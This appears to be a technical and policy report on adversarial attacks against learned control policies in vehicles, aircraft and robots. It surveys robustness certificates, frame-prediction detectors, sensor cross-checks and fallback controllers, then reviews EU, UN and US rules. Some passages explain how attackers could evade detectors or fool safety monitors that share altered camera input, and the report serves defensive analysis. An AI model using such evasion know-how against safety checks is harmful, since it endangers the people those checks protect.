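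Suppose the attacker turns a square of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white. The square covers only 1.4% of the frame, but its ℓ₂ size is √100 = 10, which is 50 times the budget even if it appears only once. The formula then gives a guarantee of almost zero. Restoring the 91% would take a σ of 10 on an image whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable. The convex-relaxation certificate does not cover the square either, because each of its pixels changes by 255 times the permitted ε.

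*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses similar noise to certify single actions as well as returns. It averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and scales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has a scaled average of *q*₁ and the next best has *q*₂, no perturbation with an ℓ₂ size below

*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*q*₂)]

can change the choice. With a σ of 0.1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, *r* is about 0.029. CROP can also put a lower limit on the return by following the other actions an attacker could cause and finding the worst outcome. The number of paths to check can grow quickly with the length of the run.

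A certificate holds only for a specified set of inputs, such as images with a patch of limited size (CertVLA) or generated runway images (TaxiNet). It also does not make the policy's normal choices any safer.

### Detecting altered frames by predicting them

A detector outside the policy can check whether each observation fits the earlier ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current game frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame and the received frame. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector reports an attack.

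If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% on the predicted frame, and 10%, 80% and 10% on the received one, the absolute differences add up to 1.4 out of a possible 2, which is a strong sign of tampering. Harmless prediction errors matter less when the comparison is between actions instead of pixels. The system can also keep playing by acting on the predicted frame.

In tests on five Atari games with faint perturbations (ε = 0.003), this defence outperformed three detectors that examine one image at a time. The difference in action probabilities still revealed attacks that lasted 200 consecutive frames. Acting on predicted frames preserved much of the score even when the attacker altered a large share of the observed frames.

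As in the tests of AD², the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could also mislead the predictor by starting to alter frames earlier, although Lin and colleagues argue that this longer attack would be easier to notice.

The method also depends on good predictions, which are much harder to make for street scenes than for games. A printed patch that stays in view would probably appear in the predicted frame too, since it was in the earlier ones. The policy might then choose the same wrong action for both frames, and the detector would miss the attack.

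### Comparing sensors

A patch that fools a camera doesn't usually affect radar, so comparing the two sensors can expose a false reading. The comparison has to allow for ordinary errors. Suppose a camera system typically misjudges the gap to the car ahead by 2 metres and a radar by 0.5. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two readings is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 metres. An alarm set at three times that value goes off when the readings differ by more than 6.2 metres.

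The check detects an attack that makes the camera report 40 metres when the radar measures 30, but not one that makes it report 35, so an attacker can still cause a limited error. A tighter threshold would reduce that error but cause more false alarms.

Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the wrong one, unless the attack affects two of the three. Some information, such as the colour of a traffic light, comes from only one kind of sensor, so other kinds can't check it.

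Accurate lidar data alone did not keep Transfuser from crashing, so the comparison has to happen outside the policy, or the policy has to learn to make it.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A *fallback controller* can limit the damage even if nobody detects the attack. A monitor checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the fallback could bring it to safety, and hands control to the fallback before the machine leaves that set of states.

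For a car that might have to stop, the calculation is simple. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* and a deceleration *b*, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. If the policy keeps driving towards a stationary obstacle, the fallback has to brake when the gap shrinks to 43 metres. It does so regardless of why the policy failed to slow down, so it also protects against unfamiliar attacks and ordinary faults.

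However, the monitor needs a true reading of the gap. If it uses the same altered camera image as the policy, and that image makes an obstacle 40 metres away appear 60 metres away, the monitor will not brake in time. A radar reading would avoid that failure. Interfuser's safety controller had a similar weakness at red lights.

A fallback protects only against dangers its designers have expressed as limits, so the X-62A's safety filter might allow a smooth turn towards the wrong target.

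An attacker might also trigger the fallback on purpose. For a robot arm, the result is usually a harmless stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane could cause a crash, so its fallback has to find a safe place to pull over. A pilotless aircraft cannot stop at all, so its fallback has to fly and land it.

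## What do safety rules and standards require?

Binding rules generally require manufacturers to identify and manage the risk of attack, but none of the rules covered here specifies numerically how robust a policy must be. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act refers most clearly to deliberately altered inputs, but it does not apply yet and will not apply directly to cars or aircraft.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

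Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its output. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

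This wording does not limit the size or form of the change, so it seems to cover a printed patch as well as a faint pixel pattern. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial changes to a model's input and natural ones, such as a change in operating conditions. A provider who tests a camera policy in rain and glare has evidence of compliance with paragraph 4 but very little for paragraph 5.

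Article 15 sets no threshold that a system must meet. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness to attack. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider defines in advance. One robot maker could therefore test against faint perturbations and another against printed patches, and their results would not be comparable.

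*Article 15*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the thoroughness of robustness testing among the points that need judgement in context. The duty is vague, but non-compliance can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Which systems it covers, and when

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

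The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products. The reasons it gives are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A surgical robot that first went on sale in July 2028 could still be on sale years later without complying with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

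An outside body assesses most products covered by Article 6(1), while the provider of a learned grid controller would generally assess its own system. National authorities can investigate either after it goes on sale.

Road vehicles and aircraft fall mainly under their own product laws because those laws already have approval procedures and specialised authorities. The Act lists them in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its articles, not including Article 15, apply to products in that section. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Cars will therefore have to meet Article 15's requirements only if the Commission includes them in those rules.

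### Road vehicles

#### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155

In the EU and many countries outside it, a national authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity part of that approval. The manufacturer must have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test whether its protective measures work. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures.

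The threats listed in an annex to the regulation include false satellite-navigation messages and tampering with what a sensor measures (the annex's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor). This comes close to an observation attack, but the annex does not list patterns that mislead a neural network. A careful manufacturer would include them in its risk assessment anyway. The regulation does not require a test with patterned signs, like the one in which a commercial car missed a stop sign, or set a maximum success rate for such attacks.

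According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, an authority must share its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, so that other authorities can comment. This review may discourage lenient assessments, but it does not give authorities a common measure of robustness.

UN R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers but not from the companies that operate automated vehicles, according to a British presentation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Someone who broke into an operator's computers might be able to send unauthorised requests to its vehicles.

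#### The new UN rules on automated driving

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that each country has to bring into its own law.

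The regulation for approvals, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It therefore cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027.

The draft requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Such a driver would not follow a patterned patch into the next lane, so a car that did would arguably fail the requirement. But the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, as the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain. A *safety case* is a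 structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If a manufacturer leaves altered inputs out of its safety case, the authority has to notice the omission.

Authorities have not yet settled what evidence they will expect. A guidance document may be ready for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a company's processes, which would avoid AI tests for individual products and new approvals for updated models. This would suit software that changes often, but it would also make the manufacturer's own testing more important, since retraining a network can change which perturbations work on it.

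#### Voluntary standards for car makers

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs in AI components and helps manufacturers derive safety requirements and collect evidence for them. It does not set a single robustness score for all networks.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is inadequate for the situation, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. An observation attack does not fit neatly into any one of these categories, because the attacker deliberately exploits an inadequacy in a network that is working as built. If a company's safety and security teams work separately, each could easily leave the problem to the other.

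#### The United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. None of the federal standards specifies how well a vehicle must resist altered camera images.

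NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity advice is more specific than any of the binding vehicle rules. The agency advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, jammed or falsified radar and lidar signals, and attempts to trigger false detections in machine-learning systems. The advice is voluntary, but a company that ignores it might find it harder to defend its design after a crash.

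The United States is a party to the agreement behind the global technical regulation. NHTSA explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The law firm Sidley describes the draft as a "safety assurance" approach without explicitly stated performance metrics, so even full adoption would not subject US cars to a numerical robustness test.

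### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify aircraft before they enter service, so the checks are stricter than for US cars. Neither agency has finished writing general rules for machine learning in flight-critical systems.

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist a pilot or work with one, but not more autonomous systems. EASA asks applicants to identify security risks specific to machine learning and to verify that a trained model is robust in adverse conditions. The paper is guidance, and the required performance depends on the application. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing methods of AI safety assurance, and it distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning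 in service. European and American standards bodies have been working on a joint standard for certifying machine learning.

Binding aviation security rules already require aircraft systems to be protected against unauthorised electronic interference. These rules would clearly apply if someone altered a camera feed inside the aircraft, but they fit a pattern painted beside a runway less well, because nobody has gained access to an electronic system.

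### Robots and medical devices

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and covers most industrial robots. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, where appropriate to the risks. Such attempts could include placing a patch in front of a robot's camera, but the regulation does not mention adversarial inputs or prescribe a test for them. Manufacturers assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unclear whether these include a policy whose weights are fixed after training.

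The 2026 changes moved machinery into Section B of the AI Act's annex, alongside cars. The Commission must therefore add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the practical effect depends on what those requirements contain. They should extend Article 15's wording on altered inputs to robots, but nobody yet knows how specific they will be.

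Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Article 15 will apply to high-risk ones directly. The industry association MedTech Europe had hoped for a single set of requirements and now looks to a separate revision of the device laws. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the Commission's proposal for that revision would move medical devices to Section B as well, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

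In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and the law requires makers of connected devices to show that they are reasonably secure. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to deceive a model as a threat. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends security testing, including attempts to break in. Neither document sets a numerical limit. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but reviewers can ask for more evidence.

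The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Status | Deliberately altered inputs | Test or numerical level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, from 2027 or 2028 | Named | Provider sets its own thresholds | Outside body or provider |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Sensor tampering named | Tests of security measures, no level | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Left mainly to the safety case | Few strict pass marks | Approval authority |
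| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not its main subject | No common level | Manufacturer or hired assessor |
| NHTSA advice, 2022 | Voluntary | Named | No level | Manufacturer |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Security risks of machine learning | Robustness checks, no common level | EASA |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 2027 | Malicious attempts in general | No level | Manufacturer or outside body |
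| FDA draft AI guidance | Non-binding | Named | No level | FDA |

### What official guidance says about mitigations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition uses the term *evasion attacks* for attacks on a trained model's input. It lists three kinds of defence that have remained comparatively effective: adversarial training, adding random noise to the input, and formal verification. All three tend to reduce accuracy or need much more computation, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks.

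NIST also warns that stronger attacks have broken many defences that looked good when first published. It recommends testing a defence against attackers who know about it and adapt to it. This is stricter than anything in Article 15, which requires "measures" without specifying how strong an attacker they must resist.

The rules contain no numbers partly because of the state of the research. A regulator could require a certificate against faint pixel changes, but a policy with one might still fail because of a sticker.

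### Why random-failure rates do not cover an attacker

Safety engineers traditionally estimate how often something will go wrong. Under official guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such targets work well for parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. They work less well for attacks, because an attacker looks for the circumstances in which the system fails and then creates them.

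Suppose a policy fails in a fraction *p* of ordinary runs and a fraction *q* of attacked runs, and someone attacks a fraction *a* of all runs. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*

If *p* is one in a million, *q* is 50% and *a* is one in 10,000, the overall rate is about 51 in a million. The attacks are rare but cause 50 of the 51 failures.

Ordinary testing measures only *p*. Three million independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about one in a million, but would reveal almost nothing about *q*. The TaxiNet tests showed the same problem on a small scale, since random disturbances left the aircraft on the runway while deliberately chosen ones of the same size pushed it off.

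Testing with attacks estimates *q* only for those attacks. The value of *a* is even harder to estimate because it depends on people's motives and opportunities, and it can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a pattern that works.

Attacks also undermine the usual reliability calculation for backups. If two cameras fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But a patch in view of both cameras can fool them at the same time, so their failures are not independent and the two rates can't simply be multiplied. Fleets have the same problem, because a pattern that fools one car may fool every car with the same software until the manufacturer updates it, whereas random faults affect only a few cars at a time.

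A useful numerical requirement would have to state, along with the failure rate, what the attacker can change, what they know about the policy and how long they can search for a weakness. Any result would hold only for attackers within those limits, and regulators would have to revise the limits as attacks improved.
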